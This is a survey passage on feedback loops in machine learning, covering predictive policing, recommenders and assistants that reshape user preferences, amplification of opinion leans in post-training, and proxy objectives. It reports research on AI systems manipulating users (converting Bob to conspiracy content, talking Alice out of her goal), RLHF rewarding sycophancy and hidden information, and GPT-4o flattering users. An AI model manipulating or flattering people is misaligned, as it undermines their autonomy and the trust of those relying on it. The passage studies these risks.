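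Farina and Perdomo's *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) calls the older requirement that a model's influence be weak and gradual "patently false in practice". It also addresses the problem that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to replace its model only a few dozen times a year. With the new method, halving the permitted error adds a roughly fixed number of deployments, whereas with the earlier approach it multiplied the number. The number of deployments also grows with the number of weights, so the method is more realistic for a small scoring model than for a large language model.

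### Patrols that follow recorded crime

In the lender example, the prediction changes what borrowers do, but a feedback loop can also form when a prediction changes only what gets recorded. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) separates loops by what a decision affects: who enters the system, what they are like, how they appear in the data, what happens to them, or which cases reach the training set. The best-known example of the last kind is predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers.

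Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this with an urn of coloured balls. A city has one officer and two districts. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in district A, and each black ball for one in district B. Every day the following happens:

1. Someone draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back.
2. The officer patrols the matching district.
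3. If the officer finds a crime there, someone adds a ball of that colour. Otherwise the urn stays the same.

Suppose the districts are equally crime-prone, so the officer has the same chance of finding a crime in either, and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the officer is sent to A and finds a crime, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and the chance of patrolling A the next day rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After another find in A, it rises to 3/4. Nobody records the crimes the officer would have found in B.

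The share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends on chance and the starting balls, not on crime. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share is equally likely, so in half of all such cities one district ends up with at least three-quarters of the patrols. A longer initial record makes the result less random but preserves any imbalance. With 60 red balls and 40 black, the long-run share of patrols in A will probably be within about five percentage points of 60 percent, although a 50 percent share would match the true crime rates. In this case the loop prevents the police from discovering the initial bias, but on average doesn't amplify it.

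Ensign and colleagues prove that if the officer finds crime even slightly more often in B than in A, such as on 11 percent of visits instead of 10 percent, B's share of patrols eventually approaches 100 percent. Each visit to B adds slightly more balls on average, which leads to more visits. The shift to B can take a very long time. A rough calculation that ignores chance shows that, at those rates and with equal starting counts, B would reach 90 percent of patrols only after A's count had grown about 3.5-billion-fold. The shift is much faster if the gap is wider and old records drop out. In a simulation with both features, based on estimated drug use in two districts of Oakland, California, patrols converged on one district within 1,000 days, although its correct share was 56.7 percent.

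The result also depends heavily on where the records come from. Residents report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby, so their reports bring the urn's proportions closer to the true crime rates. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally in the 10 and 11 percent example, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B a long-run share of 53.6 percent, close to the correct 52.4 percent. This assumes that residents of both districts report crime equally reliably. The team also simulated PredPol, a commercial policing program, and found that it seemed prone to runaway feedback even when its data included many reported crimes.

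The proposed correction discards some of the crimes that patrols discover, and a larger share where patrols are more frequent. Suppose the officer spends 90 of 100 days in A and 10 in B, and finds a crime on half of all days in either district. The records show 45 crimes in A and 5 in B. The police then drop 90 percent of the records from A and 10 percent of those from B, which leaves an average of 4.5 for each. Dividing each district's count by the number of visits would also show that the rates are equal. Discarding records this way makes the urn converge to the true ratio of crime, and the police can apply the method to the program's input without access to its code.

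The correction works only if officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search more people per visit in A than in B, the corrected records will still exaggerate crime in A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if this assumption is false. The urn model also leaves out deterrence, so patrols in the model never reduce crime.

### Whether real systems meet the conditions

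These models can show what produces a runaway loop. The lender's loop requires a response strong enough that each correction causes a bigger one. The policing loop requires records that come mostly from patrols, no allowance for uneven patrolling, and a pattern of crime that lasts long enough for the imbalance to build up. Someone investigating a real police department would therefore want to know what share of its data comes from residents' reports and whether analysts adjust for patrol hours.

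*Dissecting Performative Prediction* reports that no known dataset records how a real population responds across a full range of predictive models. Collecting one would mean deploying many models, some of them bad, on real people and waiting for them to adjust, which could take years for loan applicants. Most experiments in the field instead take an ordinary dataset and add an invented reaction to the model. These experiments can test whether an algorithm works under that reaction, but not whether people actually react that way.

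*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated three systems using partly realistic crime data from Baltimore and measured bias as unequal treatment of racial groups. Bias grew in most scenarios, but not steadily, as it did in the urn model. It could subside when reported crime shifted to other neighbourhoods, and then grow again. The simulation is evidence that changing crime patterns can interrupt the loop, but it doesn't measure what police in Baltimore did. Pagan and colleagues likewise conclude from their review and a simulation of news recommendations that feedback can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce bias.

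Other recent results relax assumptions that real systems are likely to break. Kehrenberg and colleagues survey versions of the theory for neural networks and for several companies whose models affect the same people. Some of the guarantees are weaker, since training without a bowl-shaped loss may reach only an approximately stable model, and the dynamics with several companies can become chaotic. They also warn against using these methods merely because they apply. An election forecaster might become more accurate by modeling how voters respond to the forecast, but the public would find the forecast harder to check and might suspect manipulation.

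The basic framework also assumes that the response to a model doesn't depend on earlier models. Borrowers, for example, would respond to a new interest rate in the same way whatever rates the lender had set before. "Stateful" versions let the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the current model, and retraining still converges if both influences are weak enough. Such a version is needed wherever exposure to a model changes what people want, because their tastes may not change back when the developer withdraws it.

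## Mathematical models of preferences that shift with exposure

If an AI system can change what people want, "give people what they want" no longer specifies a single goal. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant can't obey both instructions. If its developer trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice then gives up her original goal and is content.

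In performative prediction, a model can change the outcome, but the measure of success stays the same. For example, a lender counts loan defaults the same way whichever model it uses. In Alice's case, the measure also changes, because she judges the assistant by what she wants at the end, which differs from what she wanted at the start.

### When changing people pays

Researchers usually use a Markov decision process to model an AI system that acts over time. At each step, the system is in some state and takes an action, which leads to a new state with some probability and earns a reward. The goal of training is to find a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the most total reward over a set number of steps, called the *horizon*.

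Carroll and colleagues use a variable *θ* to represent a person's "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects how they judge an action, such as their preferences, beliefs or mood. Each *θ* has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change *θ* as well as the outside world. If one policy is best according to every *θ* the person could reach, the choice of policy is clear. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which of the person's possible reward functions should count.

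In a simple example, a recommender system can show conspiracy videos to a user named Bob. Bob now wants never to see them, even if he later becomes a believer, but as a believer he would always want to see them. The first video scores −100 because Bob hates it, but it converts him, so each later one scores +100. The total is therefore −100 after one video, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen, as recommender systems trained on clicks do, gains by converting him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

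Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible cognitive states and a change that can't be undone. If the person's long-run average score after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system with a long enough horizon will do best by changing them. The original person's objections lower the total score only once, so a higher score at every later step eventually outweighs them.

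A shorter horizon would remove this incentive, but it can create others. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust the recommendations less later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will favor it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid promoting clickbait.

The theorem describes the best policy for an objective, but it doesn't show that training a real product would find that policy. That depends on whether the system ever happens to exert the influence during training and gets rewarded for it.

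### Eight possible targets

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight objectives that a developer might choose instead:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards turning people into ones who are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in their first preferences |
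| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping them develop further, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system must leave their development unchanged | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
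| Privileged reward | One chosen version, such as a better-informed self | Someone has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

Final reward matters most for chatbots because ordinary RLHF resembles it. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so RLHF can reward sycophancy or hiding information.

Optimizing initial reward can harm a person, even though a system that ignores later preferences would seem to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with the case of Derek, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial wish will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he is miserable, because his earlier self would have approved.

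ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing, so no version can complain that the system's existence harmed them. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. But the original Bob vetoes every conspiracy video, so the system can only leave him alone. The same would happen if the videos were exercise classes that Bob dreaded now but would come to love. Many people would welcome that influence, even though the numbers could be identical, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone which changes are good.

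Each example in this comparison shows that an objective can fail, but not how often it would. The comparison also doesn't prove that every possible objective fails, so someone may propose a ninth that does better. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it.

### A model and its users change each other

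Bob's recommender gains by changing him. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study a loop in which tastes change although the system never plans to change them. Each item *x* that the model can produce, such as a kind of image or a style of text, has a list of features *φ*(*x*). Users have a matching list of preferences *w*, and an item's reward *r*(*x*) is the overlap between the two lists. Every round has three steps:

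1. *Users pick.* The model produces *K* candidates and users choose one. The chance that they choose *x* is e^(*τr*(*x*)) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all *K* candidates. The number *τ* is the sharpness of choice: near zero, users pick almost at random, and when it is large they nearly always take their favourite.
2. *The model retrains.* A share *η* of the training data comes from users' picks, and the rest from a fixed set of reference data. If *p* is an item's share of the model's output, then new *p* = (1 − *η*) × reference share + *η* × *p* × *H*. Here *H* is *K* times the average chance that users pick the item when it is among the candidates, so it is above 1 for items that do better than chance.
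3. *Preferences drift.* Users move a fraction *β* of the way towards the average features of the new output: new *w* = (1 − *β*) × *w* + *β* × average features.

When all the training data come from users' picks (*η* = 1), the model's output stays the same only if users equally like everything it still produces. The system can therefore remain at any single item, where the model produces only that item and users' preferences match it exactly. By the lock-in theorem, if the system starts close enough to one of these states, and no other item has the same features, the share of everything else shrinks towards zero by at least a constant factor each round.

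### Warm drafts and plain drafts

For example, suppose the email assistant can write only two kinds of draft, warm and plain, and starts by producing equal numbers of each. Users see two drafts and pick one, with a sharpness of 1. Their preferences start at 0.6 for warm and 0.4 for plain, and move halfway towards the assistant's output each round (*β* = 0.5).

If a share *p* of drafts are warm, both candidates are warm with probability *p*², and there is one of each with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). In a mixed pair, users pick the warm draft with probability *s* = 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two preferences. So

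new share of warm drafts = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*s*

In the first round the gap is 0.2 and *s* is 0.55, which gives 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.525. Users' preference for warm drafts then becomes 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.525, or about 0.562. The table continues the calculation, and repeats it with half the training data drawn from a reference set that is half warm and half plain:

| Round | Warm share, picks only | Preference for warm, picks only | Warm share, half reference data | Preference for warm, half reference data |
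|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.512 | 0.556 |
| 2 | 0.540 | 0.551 | 0.513 | 0.535 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.552 | 0.511 | 0.523 |
| 5 | 0.581 | 0.570 | 0.506 | 0.511 |
| 10 | 0.701 | 0.673 | 0.501 | 0.502 |
| 20 | 0.990 | 0.977 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Without reference data, the assistant ends up writing almost only warm drafts, and users end up wanting almost nothing else. Users' taste for warmth weakens at first because the early drafts are more evenly mixed than their preferences. It recovers once enough of the drafts are warm.

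If users' preferences had stayed at 0.6 and 0.4, the output would still have narrowed, with warm drafts reaching 73 percent by round 10 and 88 percent by round 20. But those users would still have wanted some plain drafts, and the company could have learned this by asking them. When preferences drift, users come to want plain drafts less as those drafts become rarer, until they no longer complain about the loss.

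Drift can also reverse the result. Suppose that only 30 percent of drafts are warm at the start, and everything else is as before. With fixed preferences, warm drafts would still eventually dominate. With drift, their share rises to 32 percent in the first round, but by then users have seen so many plain drafts that their preference for warm has fallen to 0.46. From then on the warm share shrinks towards zero. This case is a counterexample to the claim in Wei and colleagues' introduction that any item users even slightly prefer eventually dominates. Their theorem is narrower than that claim. With these two kinds of draft, it applies only once more than about 95 percent of drafts are warm and the preference for warm is at least 0.82. The example in the table starts well outside that region and enters it by round 18.

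Reference data prevent the lock-in, but in this model, whoever chooses the data also chooses what users will come to want. Users who initially preferred warm drafts end up with no preference, because the reference set was balanced and their tastes followed it.

### How much reference data is enough

Wei and colleagues also prove that enough reference data gives the system a single resting point, which it approaches from any start. The condition is

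*η* × (*L*ₚ + 2*L*_w) < 1

where *L*ₚ = 2e^(2*τ*)(2 + e^(2*τ*)) limits how strongly the retrained model can respond to a change in the previous model, and *L*_w = 2*τ*e^(4*τ*) limits its response to a change in preferences. At a sharpness of 1, these are about 139 and 109, so the bracket comes to 357 and *η* must be below 0.28 percent. In other words, fewer than three in every thousand training examples could come from users' picks. The assistant in the table used 500 in every thousand.

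The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, because its constants assume the worst case at every step. Solving the two-draft example directly shows that an even balance is stable, and is the only equilibrium, as long as less than 80 percent of the data come from picks. Above 80 percent, the even balance becomes unstable. At 90 percent, the warm share settles at about 87 or 13 percent, depending on where it starts.

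The theorem limits picked examples to one-sixth of the data even when users pick almost at random, and the limit soon becomes too small to be practical as sharpness increases. Wei and colleagues ran their main experiments at a sharpness of 5, where the theorem allows about one picked example in ten billion, and used one in ten. Their results fit the theorem's conclusion, but the theorem doesn't explain them because the experiments exceeded its limit.

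These experiments used real generators and simulated users. An image generator started with about 10 percent aeroplanes among ten kinds of picture, and the users cared only about aeroplanes. After 20 rounds of training only on the images they picked, more than 95 percent of the images showed aeroplanes. When the users cared only about cats, cats came to dominate instead. When half the training data was reference data, aeroplanes levelled off at around 50 percent, and when 90 percent was, the ten kinds stayed close to even. A text generator trained for users who liked sports news shifted similarly, and within ten rounds more than 90 percent of its output was about sports.

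However, the drift rate in all these runs was only 0.01, so after 20 rounds users' starting tastes still carried about 82 percent of the weight in their preferences. The experiments are good evidence that repeated picking narrows a model's output, which earlier work had already established for fixed tastes, but much weaker evidence about drift. When Wei and colleagues raised the rate to 0.3, users' taste for aeroplanes weakened at first because the early output was so mixed, and aeroplanes took over more slowly. The taste then recovered as the output narrowed, much as the taste for warm drafts did.

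Reference data cost money, so the paper also gives a method for finding the cheapest mix that keeps selected items above a minimum share. In one test, frogs, horses, ships and trucks each had to make up at least 8 percent of the images. A tailored mix with 67 percent of its data from picks met this requirement and cost about a third less than an even mix, which needed 80 percent reference data. The method does not determine which items deserve protection.

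### People who tire of what they see

The third step of the loop assumes that people come to like whatever they are shown. Wei and colleagues discuss variants in which users respond less to large gaps, or respond more to output that resembles their current taste. These variants change how fast preferences drift, but not in which direction.

Exposure can also make users like something less, as when they get bored of clickbait. Suppose that users of the email assistant drift, at the same rate as before, towards whichever kind of draft it produces less often. Warm drafts then peak at 53.5 percent in round 3 and are back near 50 percent by round 10, even without reference data. The lock-in therefore depends on whether exposure to a kind of draft makes users like it more or less.

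The right sign probably varies. A reader may get used to an email style and never think about it again, but tire of a joke after hearing it twice. The studies that Wei and colleagues cite to support their assumption found changes in people's writing, in their opinions and in the variety of what they create. These aren't quite changes in which output someone would choose next. The model also gives all users one shared set of preferences, so it can't represent one group growing to love the warm style while another gets sick of it. Wei and colleagues leave a version with several groups to future work.

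### An assistant that remembers who you were

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, models personal assistants that pull users towards their past values. Each user's assistant keeps a running record of the user's values. At each step, the record moves a fraction *λ* of the way towards the user's current values, and the assistant pulls the user a fraction *α* of the way back towards the record. Users also learn from their circumstances, copy their friends and change at random.

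Leave out the friends and the randomness, and suppose that circumstances change at a steady speed *v* while the user closes a fraction *c* of the remaining gap each step. The record then trails the user by *v*/*λ*, and the user has to trail further behind circumstances to make up for the assistant's backward pull. The user's total lag is

lag = (*v*/*c*) × (1 + *α*/*λ*)

With *v* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.1, a user without an assistant lags by 0.1. An assistant that updates its record by 5 percent a step and pulls the user with a strength of 0.2 increases the lag to 0.5.

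Users may not notice that an assistant is out of date. In the model, people rely on an assistant more when its record matches their own values, so a user who is also out of date will go on trusting it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap and recommend alignment that adapts as conditions change.

They also call *α* "alignment strength", which makes the result sound more surprising than it is. In the equations, *α* measures how hard the assistant pulls. An assistant could serve someone's values faithfully without pulling, and so cause no lag. The model also assumes that each set of circumstances has a set of values that suits it best. Tomašev and colleagues say they mean this as a measure of how well people coordinate, not as an ethical claim, and that resisting a social change can be a moral necessity.

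### Judging how a preference changed

Users of the email assistant lose a preference they might have kept. The personal assistant creates the opposite problem by preserving values its users might have outgrown. A rule against all preference change would address only the first problem. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, covers both with the requirement that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. Applying this requirement would still involve deciding which changes are legitimate.

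Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose five constraints on how a system may change someone:

- *Inner coherence*: it shouldn't set people's short-term wants against their goals, identity or values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: people shouldn't look back at the end and wish things had gone differently.
- *Bounded influence*: their preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where a baseline would have taken them. The baseline might be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.
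- *Epistemic integrity*: factual errors behind their preferences shouldn't grow.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less certain the system is about what people want, the more it should keep their options open.

In the warm-drafts example, users would endorse the outcome by round 20, because they would judge it by preferences the assistant gave them. Reflective endorsement therefore has the same weakness as the final-reward objective, since both are easiest to satisfy when the influence has worked completely. Epistemic integrity doesn't help either, because users can get used to a style without believing anything false. Bounded influence could detect the problem, because the preference for warm drafts rose from 0.6 to 0.977 and would have stayed at 0.6 without the assistant. Empowerment could also detect it, because only one draft in a hundred is now plain.

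Bounded influence requires somebody to set the limit and the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran leave both open. They also acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is wrong for someone whose existing path involves addiction or violence, because leaving that person alone may do more harm than a large change would. They haven't tested the constraints on a real system, which would have to infer preferences that nobody can observe.

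*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more a system can shape preferences, the less its developer may treat clicks or purchases as proof that users are better off, and the more the developer needs users' endorsement on reflection, disclosure, ways to object, reversibility and separate measures of well-being. Reversibility is the easiest of these to test. The email company could give some users an even mix of drafts for a few months and see whether their old taste came back.

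Kanwal and Tran argue that influence in itself is "neither bad nor avoidable", and that people already expect schools and health campaigns to shape what others want. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about tutoring systems and therapy chatbots, which would be useless if they left people unchanged. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on robots that adapt to their users, accepts influence that is open, helps people towards what they themselves want and lets them refuse once they understand it. This standard works well for an exercise coach whose client wants to get fit, but it is less helpful for Alice, because her goals are in dispute.

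An observer may also be unable to tell whose interests an AI's influence serves. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that prompts someone to stand up because their vital signs suggest a health risk, and another that gives the same prompt mainly to meet an insurer's requirements. Even if standing up is equally healthy in both cases, the motive helps predict what the agent will do next time, when the insurer's interests and the person's may differ. The paper finds that current frameworks can't reliably distinguish support from manipulation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes researchers as divided over where to draw the line.

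Some researchers have had to draw that line anyway to classify real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) doesn't count a change as value distortion if the user reflected on the AI's view, integrated it thoughtfully and felt that it represented their own values. It also excludes cases where the AI helped someone express values they already held, or where the user regretted an action but not the values behind it. These criteria sensibly avoid labelling every change of mind as harm, but they still rely partly on how the changed person feels. A slow drift over hundreds of ordinary emails would also leave little in any one conversation to classify.

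A developer who retrains a model on users' choices has to decide how to treat changes in those choices without waiting for philosophers to agree. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose answers to moral questions shift over time. The developer should give recent answers more weight if people have thought harder and changed their minds, but use methods that are robust to noise if their answers merely fluctuate. A record of the answers alone doesn't show which of these is happening.

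## How developers' choices shape model behaviour in training experiments and audits

In the simulated loop of warm and plain drafts, a formula fixed how users' picks changed the assistant's next output. Real training is less predictable because the same picks can produce different models, depending on the training method, what the model learned earlier and how it generates its answers. Researchers can measure these effects by training many copies of a model and changing one choice at a time. This gives stronger evidence about causes than comparing finished products, whose developers made thousands of choices.

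### Eleven mixtures of opinions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind using questions from the Pew Research Center's US opinion surveys. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had a high-school education or less, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each comparison, they kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

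Half of the questions went into training, each in 25 wordings, so the training set for party had 2,500 examples. The team made eleven versions of this set, raising the share of Democratic answers from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, with Republican answers making up the rest. The team used the other half of the questions to test whether a lean would carry over to topics missing from the training data.

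The team started with three *base models* (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B), which had been through the main training run but no post-training. They post-trained each model in five ways, using supervised fine-tuning alone or following it with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. In the main experiment, every stage before the last used an even mixture.

Two scores describe the result. If *D* is the number of answers that match the Democrats' most common answer and *R* the number that match the Republicans', then

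agreement = *D* / (*D* + *R*)

amplification = agreement − Democratic share of the training data

The second formula applies when Democratic answers are in the majority. When they are in the minority, the subtraction is reversed, so a positive score always means that the model leans further towards the majority side than its data does. For example, after supervised fine-tuning on 60 percent Democratic answers, Llama had an agreement score of 0.72, an amplification of 0.12. With 40 percent, its score was 0.26, an amplification of 0.14.

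### What each method does with a 60–40 split

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model on questions paired with target answers, making those answers more probable. If 60 percent of the examples for a question have the Democratic answer, the error is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 60 percent. A perfectly trained model would therefore reproduce the mixture if it sampled answers according to their probabilities. But Liu and colleagues always took the most probable answer, so such a model would give the Democratic answer every time.

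*DPO* uses pairs of answers, one marked as preferred. Its loss for each pair is

loss = −log σ(*β* × (*new* − *old*))

Here *new* is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives the preferred answer rather than the rejected one, and *old* is the same quantity for a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* is a setting, here 0.1. If the Democratic answer is the preferred one in 60 percent of pairs, the average loss is lowest when σ equals 0.6 for that answer. To reach that minimum, the log-odds of the Democratic answer must rise by 0.405/0.1, or about 4.05, so a model that started out undecided would favour that answer by 58 to 1. Training may stop before that point, but DPO still pushes the probability of the Democratic answer well above its 60 percent share of the preferences.

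*GRPO* has the model write several answers to each question (eight in this experiment) and rewards the ones that match a target. With a 60–40 mixture, the target is the Democratic answer 60 percent of the time. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for the eight, and less likely if it is below. If all eight answers are the same, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

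### When the model leans further than its data

The table gives the average amplification for party, in percentage points, on questions that the training data covered:

| Training sequence | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 13.8 | 14.6 | 16.8 |
| Then DPO | 17.9 | 17.3 | 16.1 |
| Then GRPO | 11.4 | 1.9 | 13.1 |
| Then DPO, then GRPO | 0.2 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Then GRPO, then DPO | 17.3 | 17.6 | 8.1 |

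With education and religion included, 44 of the 45 averages were above zero. Llama amplified the imbalance by 17.3 points when DPO was the last training stage, and hardly at all when GRPO was. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident in its answers that its eight attempts rarely differ, which leaves few differences for GRPO to train on.

Amplification persisted when the researchers added five times as many general exam questions to the training data, and when they started from models that a developer had already post-trained. It mostly disappeared on questions outside the training data. The models still leaned towards the majority on those questions, but in 43 of 45 averages they leaned less than the data did.

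*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, a commentary by Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), argues that models typically exaggerate the biases in their data, so cleaner data alone won't fix them. An image classifier trained on slightly biased human labels also exaggerated their bias. In the opinion experiment, however, exaggeration depended on the method and on whether the data covered the question.

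The amplification mostly disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option. Their agreement scores then stayed close to the mixture of answers in their training data, so a model trained on mostly Democratic answers still gave mostly Democratic answers.

Liu and colleagues argue that taking the most probable answer can't explain the amplification, since the amplification also appears in a score that uses all of the model's probabilities. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the score compares the model's probabilities with each group's spread of answers, and the groups are often close together. Suppose 55 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans agree with a statement. A model that gives "agree" a probability of 60 percent has exactly reproduced a 60–40 mixture of answers, yet it gets a Democratic score of 1, the highest possible.

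When the researchers listed the answer options in reverse order, the trend mostly reversed too, so more Democratic training data led to more Republican answers. The models had apparently learned, at least in part, which option number to give. The term "value preference" overstates this habit, but the experiment is still good evidence that the data mixture and training method change what a model outputs.

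### Undoing a learned preference

A developer who discovers a lean might try to remove it by training the model further on balanced data. Whether this works depends on the method. Liu and colleagues took a version of Llama that they had trained only on Republican answers and gave it another stage of training:

- A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a 50–50 mixture brought it to roughly equal agreement with both parties.
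- DPO on a 50–50 mixture left it close to where it started. It reached rough balance only with 70 percent Democratic answers.
- GRPO left it leaning Republican even when every target was Democratic.

The formulas explain most of this. With a 50–50 mixture, DPO's average loss is lowest when σ equals 0.5, which means no change from the frozen copy. Training on balanced data with DPO therefore preserves the model's existing lean. GRPO can reward only answers that the model produces, so it can't reinforce the Democratic answer in a model that never gives it.

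The sequence with the least amplification, DPO followed by GRPO, was also the worst at removing a lean the model already had. For four of eleven starting versions of Llama and eight of eleven versions of OLMo, no mixture of training data in the last stage restored balance. A rule that post-training data must be balanced would therefore affect developers very differently. If the email company decided that its assistant had become too warm and ran DPO on equal numbers of warm and plain picks, it could truthfully report balanced data and still ship an assistant that was just as warm.

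### Predicting cost instead of illness

A model can also go wrong because its objective is a poor stand-in for what the developer wants. A well-known example comes from US health care, where hospitals and insurers use commercial software to find patients who need extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one widely used program and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

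The program predicted how much a patient's care would cost rather than how ill the patient was. Two patients might have equally severe diabetes, but one sees a specialist regularly and has care costing $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and has care costing $7,000. A model that predicts both costs to the dollar will rank the first patient as needier. The health system spent less on Black patients because they had less access to care, so accurate cost predictions understated their needs.

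Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who received extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. These figures come from one product as it worked before 2019, so they don't show how common the same fault is in hospital software today.

Cost seemed a reasonable choice because it is easy to obtain and, by some measures of accuracy, tracks health well. Checking the program's cost predictions would not have exposed the problem, which could exist even if every prediction were right. To find it, the auditors needed a separate measure of health, such as signs of uncontrolled illness. User approval is also an imperfect stand-in for good advice. OpenAI learned this in 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model flatter users.

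### Leans that pass from model to model

After training a model, a developer can use it as a "teacher" in *distillation*, where it answers a set of questions and the developer trains a smaller "student" model on those answers. Liu and colleagues chose pairs of Llama teachers with opposite leans and had each answer 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, 5,000 exam questions and 5,000 school mathematics problems. They trained separate students on each set. None of the questions came from an opinion survey.

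Students of Democratic-leaning teachers nevertheless agreed more with Democrats than students of Republican-leaning teachers did. The same happened with education and religion, and with all three kinds of question. The effect was small. On the questions the teachers had been trained on, each pair of teachers differed by 62.8 percentage points on average, and their students by 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the student model.

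Part of the effect could come from preferences for particular numbers. The common-sense test has numbered options, and the two teachers in a pair differed by as much as 65 percentage points in how often they chose option 1. But the exam questions have lettered options and the mathematics answers are free text, so these preferences can't easily explain the whole effect. A company that trains a student model on another model's answers should therefore test the student for leanings, even if the answers are only about arithmetic.

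Companies can also download published weights and train them further, in which case a model's earlier training matters as well as its current political lean. Liu and colleagues compared models that all leaned Democratic after two stages of training. Some had leaned Democratic since the first stage, while others had started out Republican. When the researchers reversed half of the second stage's change to the weights, the models that had leaned Democratic throughout switched to the Republican answer on 1 percent of the questions where they had given the Democratic one, compared with 59 percent for the models that had started out Republican. An opinion test of the published model would not distinguish the two groups, but the developer's training records would.

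### Comparing models from different countries

Most outsiders have no training records and can only question the finished model. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, for example, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They then gave each description back to the same model in a new conversation and asked whether the writer seemed to view the person positively or negatively.

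The answers differed by region. Chinese companies' models, prompted in Chinese, described many Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favourably than US companies' models did when prompted in English. The US models described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists more favourably. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini gave more positive answers than xAI's Grok about figures associated with progressive causes, while Grok gave more positive answers about those associated with national sovereignty. The answers from Baidu's model were closer to the Chinese government's positions than those from Alibaba's, which seems to be aimed more at an international market.

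These comparisons don't reveal why the models differ. Suppose a Chinese model describes a Hong Kong activist coldly. Its developer may have trained it to do so, perhaps because the law required it. The model may have picked up the tone from web pages in its training data, without anyone at the company considering the matter. Or the Chinese prompt may have made Chinese-language sources more influential, in which case an American model might respond similarly. Comparing Chinese models prompted in Chinese with American models prompted in English can't separate these explanations, because the company, the data and the language all differ.

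Prompting every model in the same language removes one of these differences. Buyl and colleagues also found regional gaps when they averaged over languages, and they infer that developers' design choices matter. But these choices include which texts to train on, and a developer may choose texts for quality or price and get the texts' political slant as a side effect. Buyl and colleagues say they did not aim to identify causes. The paper's title goes further than their evidence, since they measured where each model's creator was based but not what any creator believed.

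### Models that decline to answer

Other researchers dispute how far models have political views. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 105 statements about economic and social policy, letting them respond freely. A separate model sorted the responses into four levels of agreement or a fifth category, "prefer not to answer". ChatGPT 3.5 avoided taking a position 92.55 percent of the time, and a small Llama model did so 55.02 percent of the time.

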